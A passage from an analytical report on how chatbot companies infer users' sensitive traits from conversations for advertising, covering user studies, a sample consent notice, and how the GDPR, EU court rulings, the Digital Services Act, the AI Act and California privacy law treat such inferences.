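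On average, participants rated their wish to see the guesses at 6.1 out of 7. But five called the display uncomfortable, and seven worried about privacy, including three who mentioned targeted advertising. One participant still wanted the dashboard because, if the guess was always there, she would rather see it and be able to adjust it.

A later study by Monteiro and colleagues also found that users were curious and surprised, and wanted to correct mistakes. But their tool inferred traits from chat text, so the study did not test whether probes can detect the traits a model infers internally. The dashboard was less accurate for women (59% over all messages) than for men (70%), and Zaman and Garimella later found a similar difference in real ChatGPT histories.

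The probes' accuracy deserves more caution because it fell from 94–98% on synthetic conversations to 78% with people. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) found a similar drop with a different method. A model extracted lasting traits from conversations, and three people other than the users judged whether the text supported them. The judges found problems with an additional 22% of the traits when the conversations were real instead of synthetic. Over half of the traits they were unsure about exaggerated thin evidence, such as a claim that someone was learning French based on one translation request. The judges often disagreed with one another, but Monteiro's participants complained of the same kind of error.

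A dashboard in a commercial chatbot would therefore show people many wrong guesses unless the company filtered the guesses first. In a small trial by Zhang and colleagues, a second model flagged weakly supported traits for revision, which raised the share of traits that people accepted from 58% to over 90%.

### What people expect to happen to their chats

The most detailed survey evidence comes from Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. They asked 300 American ChatGPT users to judge 30 short scenarios each, in which someone shared the user's conversations with an outside organisation. The scenarios differed in the recipient, its location and purpose, the content, whether the user had consented, and whether the conversations were anonymous and free of identifying details.

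Only consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details affected how acceptable people found sharing the chats. The recipient (a hospital or a technology company) and the purpose (research or advertising) made no detectable difference.

This can be reconciled with Monteiro and colleagues' finding that participants cared a great deal about the recipient. Those participants mainly distinguished the chatbot company from everybody else, and rated advertisers and other companies' tools much alike. Tran and colleagues compared only outsiders. Both results are consistent with people objecting when a service they chose to use passes information to outsiders without their permission.

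Many people do not know when their private information has become public. *Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) analysed 100,342 ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini conversations that users had turned into shareable links and search engines had then indexed. About 8% contained private details, most often locations, names and other personal descriptions. The public backlash when the indexing became known suggests that many users had not understood how easily strangers could find the links.

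In the 407 long conversations that contained private details, 60% of those details appeared in the last quarter. The researchers suggest that people become less careful as they go on, though some may just reach the specifics late. Either way, a consent request at the start of such a chat would come before people had written most of what it covered. The study counted details that people disclosed, so it can't show whether they foresaw any inferences. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* reports that ChatGPT's memory sometimes turned a passing mention of symptoms into a lasting diagnosis, which few people describing a headache would expect.

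Surveys about advertising show that people can expect something without accepting it. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports an April 2025 survey of 48 people. Of these, 56% expected advertisements in chatbots' answers within a year, but only 4% found them acceptable and 65% found them unacceptable.

Larger surveys give different impressions depending on the question and who asked it. Research by Adblock Plus, which makes ad-blocking software, found that 72% of American adults were concerned that private conversations with AI assistants would be used to target them, according to Compare the Cloud's *Inside the AI ad economy*. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* draws on a February 2026 poll of 409 adults in the United States, Britain and Canada, and concludes that the vast majority will accept some ads in return for a free service. A person could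 easily hold both views. Neither finding shows whether people would accept ads based on a trait they had never mentioned.

### Whether people act on their concerns

In the survey by Tran and colleagues, 82% of users called chatbot conversations sensitive, yet 47% said they discussed health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances. Some would conclude that people do not mind much.

Someone who describes a rash to a chatbot shows only that they think the answer is worth the risk, not that they would let an advertiser benefit from what they disclosed. They also cannot weigh an inference they do not foresee. People may also fail to use a privacy control because they have never heard of it. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) cites an older industry report about a "Do Not Track" button, which asked websites not to follow users. In that report, 93% of internet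 users said they would use the button or already did, but only 22% knew it existed.

The objection still has some force, because questions about privacy make people think about risks they would otherwise ignore. Even so, 28% of participants in *Beyond PII* were not at all concerned about any of the four inferences they saw. One of Monteiro's participants said she could put up with being "a little creeped out" if the result saved her time. The choices people make when a company asks them plainly, and they lose nothing by refusing, would be better evidence than surveys or everyday use.

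### The costs of showing an inference

Seeing an inference can be upsetting even when it is accurate and nobody else will see it. One participant in the study by Monteiro and colleagues read an inference that she had persevered while caring for someone and taking demanding courses. It brought back memories of that time, and she was shocked at how much she had told OpenAI. Correcting an inference can also hurt. One of Chen's participants pointed out that a poor person might not enjoy having to set their economic status to "low".

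Displaying inferences can also create a new record. Monteiro's tool had to send old messages through OpenAI's systems again and write down hundreds of claims per person, many of which had only been implicit in the chats. The researchers limited this risk by keeping the results inside the tool and collecting only what participants chose to share. A company could produce an inference when a user asked to see it and delete it afterwards. Chen's dashboard shows that a company could also display a guess during a conversation without adding it to a lasting profile.

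A company could not reasonably ask users about every inference, since a user would need more than an hour to read 411 of them at ten seconds each. The evidence suggests asking when an inference is sensitive, when the company wants to keep it, or when it would serve advertisers or other outsiders. Most people in these studies did not object to inferences that helped a chatbot answer their questions.

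### What a request for consent would have to show

Suppose a chatbot company wants to find carers for the stairlift advertisements in the earlier example. It first asks each user, separately from its general terms, whether it may make guesses about their family for advertising. One user agrees. Some weeks later, the company makes a guess and shows her this invented notice before using it:

> May we use this guess to choose ads for you?
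>
> We think you may be looking after an older relative. We base this on three of your chats, about pill organisers, power of attorney and insuring an empty house. You can open them here. About four in ten people who get this guess are not carers.
>
> If you agree, we will use it for 30 days to choose ads in this app, such as ads for stairlifts and home care. We will not give it to advertisers, but an advertiser may work it out if you click on its ad.
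>
> If you refuse, we will delete the guess and stop using these chats to choose ads. Your chatbot will work exactly as before.
>
> Yes / No / This is wrong / Stop guessing about my family

The links to her chats let her see whether the company has mistaken a work task or a friend's problem for her own. To give the error rate, the company would have to check its guesses against what a sample of users said about themselves. The time limit matters because her relative may recover, move or die, and she may not want stairlift advertisements afterwards. If she chooses "This is wrong", the company should delete the guess without asking for the right answer, so that she doesn't have to disclose more to correct it.

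Her refusal must also cover proxies for the trait, so the company could no longer use her question about pill organisers to target her with stairlift advertisements. If she later asked about stairlifts, she might still see an advertisement for them beside her question, but she would know why.

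## How European data protection law treats inferred traits

No European law requires a notice like the one for the stairlift advertisements, but the GDPR already requires parts of it when a company's guess concerns health, religion or another special category. If the law classifies the guess as personal data, the company needs a legal basis for using it and must answer the user's requests to see or correct it. If the guess is also special category data, the GDPR forbids the company to use it unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. The most important exception for advertising is explicit consent.

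### When an inferred trait is personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The definition does not depend on where the information came from or whether it is true. The label "diabetic" on a user's account is therefore her personal data whether she supplied it or a model guessed it, even if the guess is wrong. The right to correct inaccurate personal data would make little sense if false information did not count as personal data.

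The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has confirmed that opinions can be personal data. Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant, had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. In 2017 the court held that the examiner's comments were his personal data because they assessed him. It had taken a narrower view in 2014, when it held that an official's legal analysis of a person's application to live in the Netherlands was not itself the applicant's personal data. A chatbot company's guess about a user is more like the examiner's comments, because it is a judgement about a person and not about the law.

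General statistics become personal data only when someone applies them to an individual, as in Custers and Vrabec's example of John the gamer. In *When can we use special category data in our ADM?*, draft guidance on automated decision-making updated in March 2026, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office takes the same view of systems that predict from population patterns. A user whose file contains the entry "diabetes: 40%" can therefore challenge the entry under the GDPR, but not the general rule that produced it.

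The definition applies less clearly to an unrecorded guess that a model makes while composing an answer. Chen and colleagues read such guesses from the numbers inside Llama 2. A company that never extracts them could still argue that it holds only the user's messages, which are personal data in any case.

### How the Court of Justice treats data that reveal a trait

Three judgments have settled that data can belong to a special category even if the sensitive fact appears nowhere in them.

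The Court of Justice of the EU decided the first, *OT*, in August 2022. Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published much of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. The commission found that one head, known as OT, had broken the law by not filing a declaration. Readers can often deduce someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name, even though the name is not sensitive in itself. The Lithuanian court hearing the case asked whether publishing such names counted as processing special category data.

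Article 9 of the GDPR covers data "revealing" ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or union membership, but data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. The Court accepted that "concerning" seems to require a more direct link between the data and the trait. It still applied the same test to both groups, partly because the GDPR's definition of health data uses "reveal", and partly because a narrow reading would defeat the purpose of the extra protection. Data from which someone can deduce a person's sexual orientation are therefore special category data. The Court also found that publishing partners' names went further than was necessary to fight corruption.

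*Meta Platforms*, which the Court of Justice of the EU decided in July 2023, extended this reasoning to online tracking. Germany's competition authority had objected to Meta linking people's Facebook accounts with their visits to other websites and apps. Visits to some of those sites, such as a political party's, can reveal a lot about a person. The Court held that Meta was processing special category data if the information it collected could reveal a sensitive trait of the user or anyone else. It did not matter whether the inference was correct or whether Meta was trying to make it. The German court still had to check what the data revealed.

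The GDPR lifts the ban for data that people have "manifestly made public", but in the same judgment the Court read this exception strictly. Visiting a website does not make the visit public. Information that someone types into a site qualifies only if they deliberately chose to show it to an unlimited number of people. Someone asking a chatbot a question has not done that. The Court also ruled that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together in bulk and cannot separate the items at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. A long chat history will usually contain at least one sensitive item, since the donors in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* disclosed health information in about a fifth of their conversations.

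The third case, *Lindenapotheke* (2024), shows how little certainty the Court of Justice of the EU requires to treat information as health data. A German pharmacist used Amazon to sell non-prescription medicines that only pharmacies may sell. Customers entered their name, a delivery address and details of the medicine. A competing pharmacist sued, claiming the seller was processing health data without explicit consent. Germany's Federal Court of Justice was unsure whether this information was health data, because a customer might be buying for someone else.

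In *Lindenapotheke*, the Court of Justice held that data about customers' medicine orders is health data. An order links a person to a medicine and its uses, so someone can draw a conclusion about that person's health, and the conclusion need only be probable. The Court refused to distinguish between kinds of medicine. It added that an order can also expose another person's health, for example if the customer has it delivered to a relative's home. According to Bird & Bird's *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision*, the Advocate General, who advises the Court, had recommended the opposite answer.

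The same judgment lets competitors sue over GDPR breaches if national unfair competition law allows it. This partly addresses harms that users never notice, because a rival company has the money and motive to look for them.

The Court has not specified how probable a conclusion must be. If any probability were enough, even the chats of people who never asked about carbohydrates would be health data, since about 5% of them have diabetes in the invented survey. A court could distinguish a medicine, which has a known medical use, from a question about bread, which has many ordinary explanations. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), a German site for legal scholarship, the provision is difficult to apply because, with AI, anything may turn out to be relevant to a sensitive trait. Solove similarly warns that the special categories could come to cover everything.

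### The British test of intention

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, with the same list of special categories, but its regulator, the ICO, tells organisations to apply a different test to inferences. According to the ICO's *What is special category data?*, inferred data fall under Article 9 if an organisation intends to make an inference linked to a special category, or to treat someone differently because of such an inference. This applies however confident the organisation is in the inference.

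Inside Privacy's *UK ICO publishes new guidance on special category data* describes the ICO's earlier guidance, under which Article 9 covered an inference drawn with "a reasonable degree of certainty" but not an educated guess. Under that guidance, Article 9 also applied whenever an organisation set out to infer a special category, even if its statistics were weak. When the ICO dropped the reference to certainty in April 2024, it said that its underlying position had not changed.

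In one of its examples, a social media user posts that they are at a place of worship. The post alone is unlikely to be special category data, because visitors are not always believers. It becomes special category data if the platform infers the user's religion from it or uses the inference to target advertisements. Similarly, a shop can keep a list of customers' surnames without meeting the conditions of Article 9, even though many surnames suggest an ethnic background.

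The two tests give different answers for the chatbot user who asks where to buy halal meat for a dinner party.

| What the company does | Court of Justice | ICO |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the question and stores the chat | Special category data if the chat can reveal her religion or a guest's | Probably not special category data |
| Wrongly labels her "Muslim" | Special category data | Special category data |
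| Shows her advertisements for Ramadan food because it takes her for a Muslim | Special category data | Special category data |
| Uses a system that learns, without anyone intending it, to show such users advertisements for pilgrimages | Special category data if the information used can reveal religion | Arguable |

The ICO's test is easier to apply to ordinary conversation, and it fits the view that the law should regulate uses. Its weakness is the case in the last row, where a company can build a system that finds proxies on its own and then truthfully say it never intended to infer anyone's religion. The ICO asks organisations to consider fairness when there is an obvious risk that others could draw a sensitive conclusion from their data, which is a milder duty than a ban.

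Both tests use the same list of special categories, and the ICO says explicitly that financial data are not on it.

### What consent has to be

Ordinary consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Article 7 also requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it (quoted in the Court of Justice of the EU's *Schrems v Meta*, 2024). Anyone judging whether consent was freely given must take "utmost account" of whether the service depended on consent to unnecessary uses of data. In *Meta Platforms* the Court held that users must be able to refuse particular uses of their data without giving up the service, although the company may, if necessary, charge an appropriate fee for an equivalent version without those uses.

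For special category data, consent must also be explicit. In *Lindenapotheke* the Court described this as consent to one or more operations whose characteristics and purposes the company has explained accurately, comprehensively and in a way that is easy to understand. Under the ICO's draft guidance on automated decisions, an organisation should name the type of sensitive data, such as health, ask for this consent separately from any other, and obtain a clear spoken or written statement.

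A user who switches on "personalised ads" has therefore not given explicit consent to health inferences unless the company told her in the request that health was involved. In the stairlift example, the first request came close to this standard because it was separate and named the subject and the purpose. Showing her each guess before using it goes further than the law requires. The law also doesn't require that people be able to foresee specific inferences. A company could explain its purposes properly to the participants in *Beyond PII* and obtain their valid consent, even though they would still have little idea what a model could infer from their messages.

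The advertising industry's advice shows that explicit consent is rare in practice. *Digital advertising guidance*, from IAB UK, the trade body for online advertising in Britain, tells companies not to process special category data, including by inference, unless they have a process for obtaining explicit consent. It also says that such consent may be difficult to get. The industry's standard system for collecting people's choices, the Transparency and Consent Framework, cannot record it. A chatbot company is better placed to obtain explicit consent than most advertisers because its users have accounts and it can ask them directly.

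### An advertisement chosen from a list of symptoms

Suppose a woman in France uses ChatGPT's free plan. She writes that she is thirsty all day, gets up several times a night to use the toilet and has lost weight without trying, and she asks whether she should drink less in the evening. She names no illness and may not suspect one, though a doctor would think of diabetes. An advertisement for sugar-free drinks appears below the answer. She has not agreed to personalised advertising, so the system chose the advertisement from the current chat, with OpenAI's legitimate interests as the legal basis. OpenAI's rules are meant to keep advertisements out of such conversations, so the example assumes that its check missed this one.

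The main argument against the company is that legitimate interests cannot by themselves justify using health data, because they are a legal basis under Article 6 but not an exception under Article 9. Her symptoms are health data even without a diagnosis, since the definition covers anything that reveals something about a person's state of health. Under the Court's reasoning, the company's case would be no stronger because the company used its system to find a product to sell rather than to detect an illness, or because she might have been describing her father.

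The company's legal basis could fail even if the chat were not health data. Under *Meta Platforms*, a company can rely on a legitimate interest to use data only if it has such an interest, cannot reasonably achieve it as effectively by less intrusive means, and does not override the user's interests and rights. The Court accepted that marketing can be a legitimate interest, but held that Facebook users cannot reasonably expect the platform to use their data for personalised advertising without their consent, even though the service is free.

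OpenAI could reply that *Meta Platforms* concerned a very different practice. The Court stressed that Meta's processing was particularly extensive and covered a large part of what users did online. An advertisement matched to one conversation and shown on the same service is more like an advertisement beside search results, which most people expect. The legal scholar Mikołaj Barczentewicz argues in *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case Part 2* that the judgment did not settle whether even Meta could rely on legitimate interests for personalised advertising. The Court's formal answer gives his view some support, since it only lists the conditions. His view is harder to reconcile with the Court's reasoning, where it stated that users' interests override Meta's.

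A second defence is that the critics' argument goes too far, because it would restrict a chatbot's answers as well as advertising. If Article 9 applies to symptoms mentioned in a chat, the company needs an exception even to answer the question. Article 9 has no general exception for providing a service the user has requested, so a chatbot might need explicit consent before discussing a headache. This is a real difficulty for anyone running a chatbot in Europe, but it is a reason to obtain explicit consent for the answers. That consent would not cover advertising, which is a separate purpose.

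The check for sensitive topics raises a similar problem. Recognising that a chat is about the user's own health is an intentional health inference, so it falls under both the ICO's test and the Court's, and it is hard to see which exception would cover it without the user's consent. Both tests apply whether the inference is used to protect the user or to exploit them, though a regulator would have little reason to punish a company for trying to protect people.

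The critics have the stronger case in this example. Once the symptoms count as health data, the company needs an exception under Article 9, and legitimate interests are not one. The company would have a much better case if the user had asked about hiking trails and seen an advertisement for boots. None of the three judgments concerns a chatbot, and ChatGPT only began showing advertisements to European users in late August 2026, which left regulators and courts little time to consider them that year.

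### Which rights reach an inference

An inferred trait is personal data, so most of the GDPR's individual rights apply to it, but some are less useful than they are for data people supplied themselves.

The right of access (Article 15) entitles users to a copy of the data a company holds about them, including its conclusions about them. Participants in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* used this right to obtain ChatGPT's notes about them. A company can hold back material that would expose trade secrets, but under the GDPR's preamble this should not lead it to refuse all information. The right doesn't help users find a guess that the company has already deleted, or one that it never recorded as a label because it chose advertisements using a proxy for the trait.

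People have a stronger claim to an explanation when a computer makes a decision about them that has legal or similarly serious effects. In one case, a phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held in 2025 that she could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into a score. Few advertisements have effects serious enough for this rule to apply.

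The right to correction (Article 16) works well for a false statement of fact, such as the wrong religion, but less well for a probability. A user without diabetes could challenge a recorded 40% probability of diabetes with a blood test result, but that would disclose more about her health.

The right to object (Article 21) is the strongest of these rights in advertising. If a company relies on legitimate interests, it must stop processing a user's data when they object, unless it has compelling reasons to continue. If the purpose is direct marketing, it must always stop, including any profiling for that marketing. An advertisement chosen using a user's chat arguably counts as direct marketing. OpenAI lets free users in Europe refuse all advertisements but gives those who do fewer messages. The GDPR requires companies to act on objections free of charge, and it is debatable whether a smaller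 message allowance is a charge.

Under Article 17, users can have data erased if they withdraw their consent, successfully object or show that the company had no right to use the data. Erasing an inferred trait achieves little on its own, because a company that keeps the chats can infer the trait again. The user also needs to object to the inference or delete the chats.

The right to move data to another service (Article 20) probably does not cover inferences. It applies only to data that a person has "provided" and that the company processes on the basis of consent or a contract. In 2017 the Article 29 Working Party interpreted "provided" to include data that a service observes, such as search history, but not conclusions that the company draws. A user who switches chatbots could therefore take her messages but not the profile built from them. She would lose some convenience but little privacy,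 since the new company could draw its own conclusions from the messages.

Users must know about all these rights and act on them to benefit. The Court has also limited what companies may do when nobody complains. In *Schrems v Meta*, decided on the same day as *Lindenapotheke*, it held that a social network may not use, for targeted advertising, all the personal data it obtains without any time limit or distinction between types of data. The same principle would count against a chatbot company that mined years of conversations indiscriminately.

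### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online intermediaries, contains a stricter rule. Article 26(3) bars online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling that uses special category data, even with their consent. A platform that had a user's explicit permission to infer her religion still could not use that inference to target advertisements to her.

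However, the ban applies only to "providers of online platforms". The DSA defines these as services that store information for their users and disseminate it to the public, as Facebook and YouTube do. It defines search engines separately, and Article 26 does not mention them.

This matters because the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA) on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function had about 159.1 million in the six months to March 2026, and no AI chatbot had received the designation before, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note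 that these search users are only some of ChatGPT's users. They add that the DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, which ChatGPT could not do when it first appeared.

The wording of the ban on sensitive profiling therefore does not cover ChatGPT as a search engine. Whether the ban applies is still not entirely clear, because the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* states that ChatGPT was already subject to the general obligations for online platforms and search engines, while Vermeulen and Lemoine mention only those for search engines. A part of ChatGPT that lets users publish chatbots or other content for the public might qualify as a platform, but an advertisement below a private answer would be harder to describe as part of one.

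If Meta used conversations with its assistant to choose advertisements on Facebook or Instagram in the EU, the ban would apply, because those services are platforms. But a company that showed the same advertisement to the same person in a search engine would have to comply only with the GDPR.

The designation brings other duties, which OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet. It must assess and reduce the risks its service creates, including risks to fundamental rights and to users' mental and physical well-being. It must also pay for an independent audit every year. According to Search Engine Journal, very large services that show advertisements must keep a public archive of them, and those that use recommender systems must offer an option that does not rely on profiling. Vetted researchers can request data. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

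The archive and researcher access may be especially useful for studying inference. Researchers could compare the advertisements shown in ChatGPT with OpenAI's statements about sensitive topics, and perhaps learn how often advertisements appear beside conversations about illness.

### Why the AI Act's ban does not reach text

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to deduce their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, but this list does not include health.

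Biometric data come from the technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or a fingerprint. A message that mentions evening prayers is evidence of the writer's religion because of its meaning, not because it measures their body or behaviour. The AI Act therefore prohibits a company from inferring a user's religion from a photograph of their face but not from a chat, though the GDPR applies to both.

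The ICO treats voice recognition and the analysis of typing patterns as biometric techniques for identifying people. A chatbot that guessed a user's ethnicity from the sound of her voice would probably fall under the ban, and one that guessed it from her typing rhythm might. Her choice and order of words are also behaviour, and models can sometimes identify authors from them, but treating all writing as biometric data would be a very broad reading of the definition.

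Another part of Article 5, which can apply to text, prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation if they materially distort someone's behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that inferred that a user was deep in debt and persuaded her to take out a ruinous loan might break this rule. The rule would apply because of how the chatbot used the inference, which is the approach Solove prefers.

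The EU has already amended the AI Act once, and the changes are now in force, according to InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026). They postpone the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, ban systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and allow companies to process personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. None of the changes InfoCom describes extends the ban on biometric inference to text.

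### The proposal to change the GDPR

The Digital Omnibus, a separate proposal that the European Commission published in November 2025, would amend the GDPR itself. It is not yet law.

A leaked draft of the EU's Digital Omnibus would have reversed the Court's case law. According to Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package* (2025), a law firm's summary, Article 9 would have protected only data that directly reveal a sensitive trait, leaving out traits inferred by profiling. It would still have protected a statement such as "I am Muslim", but no longer a pattern of visits to a clinic or a political website, according to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*.

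The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research institute, illustrated its objection with the example of a courier company that tracks its employees' work phones. The company notices that one employee regularly visits a health clinic at lunchtime and infers an illness. Under the draft, the company could have kept this inference on record for promotion decisions without meeting the conditions of Article 9.

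The narrower rule would have made it easier for companies to know which data were special, and they would not have had to treat almost any chatbot conversation as potentially sensitive. But it would have protected people least when they have the least control. A user who chose to tell a chatbot her religion would have had more protection than one who kept it to herself and asked about halal butchers. The rule might not even have helped the company in the symptoms example, because the woman stated her symptoms directly and only the guess that she had diabetes would clearly have lost its protection.

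The Commission dropped the idea before publishing its official proposal, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*. Anu Talus, then chair of the European Data Protection Board, said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

The official proposal still contains a new exception to Article 9 for developing and operating AI systems. The Commission presented it as a way to deal with sensitive data that remain in training material or models despite efforts to keep them out. On that reading, it would not cover a system that uses a person's symptoms to select an advertisement. But "operating" is broad, and companies would probably argue that it covers more than this.

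The Commission also wanted to change the definition of personal data. Mondaq's *EU Omnibus* explains that information could then be personal data for one organisation but not for another that had no reasonable means of identifying the person. If a chatbot company passed on conversations without names, and the recipient could show that it had no reasonable means of identifying the writers, the GDPR would not restrict what the recipient inferred about them. This is becoming harder to show, because a model that can infer a writer's town, age and job also makes the writer easier to identify.

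Any change needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed an early Council text that had removed several of the Commission's changes, including the new definition of personal data. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the Council's official position, agreed on 21 October 2026. That position keeps the current definition and, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), adds an article on when data stripped of direct identifiers still count as personal. The article follows a recent Court ruling that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another.

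The Council kept the exception for AI systems but added safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The Council would also let companies refuse some access requests as excessive. Lewis Silkin gives the example of someone who sends many near-identical requests solely to harm the company. That example should not cover a user who wants to see what a chatbot company has inferred about her, but a company might try to apply the rule more widely.

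The Council agreed its position before the Parliament had agreed its own. Negotiations between the two would begin only once the Parliament had done so, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Members of the Parliament had tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and electronic privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking*. The narrower definition of sensitive data could return during the negotiations. Until the EU adopts a change, the Court's broad reading of Article 9 remains the law.

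## How American privacy law treats inferred traits

The United States has no general federal privacy statute comparable to the GDPR. Bonta and Lee (2022) explain in *Opinion No. 20-303* that federal law on personal information developed sector by sector. One act covers health care providers and insurers, another covers financial institutions, and a third covers information collected from children under 13. Federal law therefore protects what a woman tells her doctor about nausea and poor sleep. If she tells a chatbot the same thing, the health privacy act normally doesn't apply, because the company that runs the chatbot is neither a provider nor an insurer.

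States have filled part of this gap. Colorado has rules on "sensitive data inferences", Washington's health-data act covers health information derived from other data, and Maryland limits what companies may do with sensitive data. The California Consumer Privacy Act, which took effect in January 2020, was the first law of its kind in the country. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, and his deputy Susan Duncan Lee explained in detail how it applies to inferences. Their analysis applies only to California residents.

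### When California treats a guess as personal information

California passed its privacy law after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The British political consultancy obtained information about roughly 87 million Facebook users, inferred their political leanings and used the results to target advertising in the 2016 presidential campaign. Bonta and Lee conclude that inferences "appear to be at the heart of the problems" the law addresses.

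The law lists inferences as a type of personal information and lets people ask a company for the specific information it has collected about them. Kevin Kiley, a member of the state assembly, asked whether this right covers conclusions the company has reached itself. Bonta and Lee concluded that it does, because the law refers to information collected "about" a consumer, not only from one. They rejected the argument that a company generates such conclusions rather than collecting them. A company must therefore disclose labels such as "married", "homeowner" or "likely voter" to the person they describe.

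An inference must meet two conditions before a company has to disclose it. First, the company must have drawn it from the kinds of information listed in the law, which include online activity, purchases and location. This condition is easy to meet, and inferences from public records meet it too, even though the company need not disclose the records themselves. Second, the company must use the inference to create a profile of the consumer. Bonta and Lee give the example of a shop that works out a customer's nine-digit ZIP code to deliver a parcel and then deletes it. The shop need not disclose the ZIP code because it has not used it to predict anything about the customer.

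Whether an inference meets the second condition depends on how the company uses it. If a chatbot infers from a question about paracetamol that the patient is a small child, and uses this only to give a safe dose, the company has a good argument that it has created no profile. If the company keeps the label "parent of a small child" and uses it to choose advertisements, the label is part of a profile. European law has no such condition, because it treats any information relating to an identifiable person as personal data.

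The summaries and search queries that ChatGPT's advertising system writes are harder to classify. Bonta and Lee exclude inferences that a company uses for purposes other than "predicting, targeting, or affecting consumer behavior". Choosing an advertisement is targeting, so this exclusion does not cover them. A company could argue that a query such as "cheap second-hand pram" describes a product, not a person. Even if that argument failed, a user can obtain only what the company still holds when she asks.

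The opinion is legal advice, not a court ruling. It dates from March 2022, before the amendments that California's voters approved in 2020 took full effect in January 2023, but Bonta and Lee considered those amendments and found that they did not change the conclusion.

### What Californians can do about a guess

Companies had warned the attorney general that disclosing inferences could reveal their trade secrets, but none gave a concrete example. Bonta and Lee conclude that a company can keep its algorithm secret but must normally tell a person what it has inferred about her. If it refuses, it must explain why, with more than a bare claim of "proprietary information", and prove that the inference itself is a trade secret.

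This answers most of the industry's objection to broad access rights, but not the worry about users who pool their labels. Under California's trade secrets law, reverse engineering is not an improper way to learn a secret, so the company might have no claim against a competitor who worked out its method from those labels.

Users may find it harder to delete an inference than to see it. Bonta and Lee describe the right to delete as covering information that a business collects *from* a consumer, and their case for access to inferences depends on the difference between information collected "from" a consumer and information collected "about" one. If a court applied that distinction to deletion, a user could have her chats deleted but not the guess that a model had made from them. The opinion does not address this, and a court could read the right more broadly.

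Californians can also refuse to let a company sell their information, and the company must still give them the same service at the same price. The voters' amendments added the rights to have inaccurate information corrected and to limit the use of sensitive information.

The right to limit has an exception for data that a company collects for purposes other than inferring a person's characteristics. A company whose chatbot uses a remark about nausea only to answer the user's question would have a good claim to this exception. The claim would be much weaker if the company also searched such remarks for advertising purposes. Because the exception depends on the company's purpose, it works poorly when a system finds proxies on its own, as does the British regulator's test.

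None of these rights requires a company to ask users before it infers a trait. The company must tell them, at or before collection, what kinds of information it will collect and why, and they can then object to some of the uses. The law treats users who say nothing as if they had no objection, which benefits a company when its users do not foresee what it can infer.

Enforcement is also limited, because people can sue under this law only over certain data breaches. If a company wrongly withholds its inferences about a user, the user must rely on the attorney general or the state's privacy agency to act.

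### The lawsuit over tracking code in ChatGPT

Users who want to sue over their chats have therefore turned to older laws against wiretapping. On 13 May 2026 Amargo Couture, a ChatGPT user from San Diego, sued OpenAI in the federal court for the Southern District of California. She wants to represent everyone in the United States who has entered queries on ChatGPT's website. *Class Action Complaint* (2026), written by her lawyers at Bursor & Fisher, accuses OpenAI of disclosing private conversations to Meta and Google without consent. Couture says she asked ChatGPT about her health and finances.

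The alleged route is the Pixel, ordinary advertising code that Meta offers websites to help them measure their advertising and reach past visitors again. According to Bursor & Fisher, when someone opens a page containing the code, their browser sends a separate message to Meta at the same time as it communicates with the site. That message includes cookies, and if the user is logged in to Facebook, one of them contains an account number that leads to their profile.

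The second message allegedly included the chat's title. PPC Land's *OpenAI's ChatGPT secretly sent your queries to Meta and Google, lawsuit claims* describes a recording of network traffic in the complaint that shows the title "Super Bowl 2005 Winner" going to Meta with the cookies. Google allegedly received the chat's title and web address, along with a hashed version of the user's email address. Hashing turns an email address into a fixed string of characters. The complaint claims that Google can decrypt the string. Strictly speaking, hashes can't be decrypted, but Google could hash the email addresses it already has and look for a match.

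These are allegations. A recording of one chat about football, if accurate, shows that titles could reach Meta. It does not show that Couture's questions about her health reached Meta, or what Meta did with the titles.

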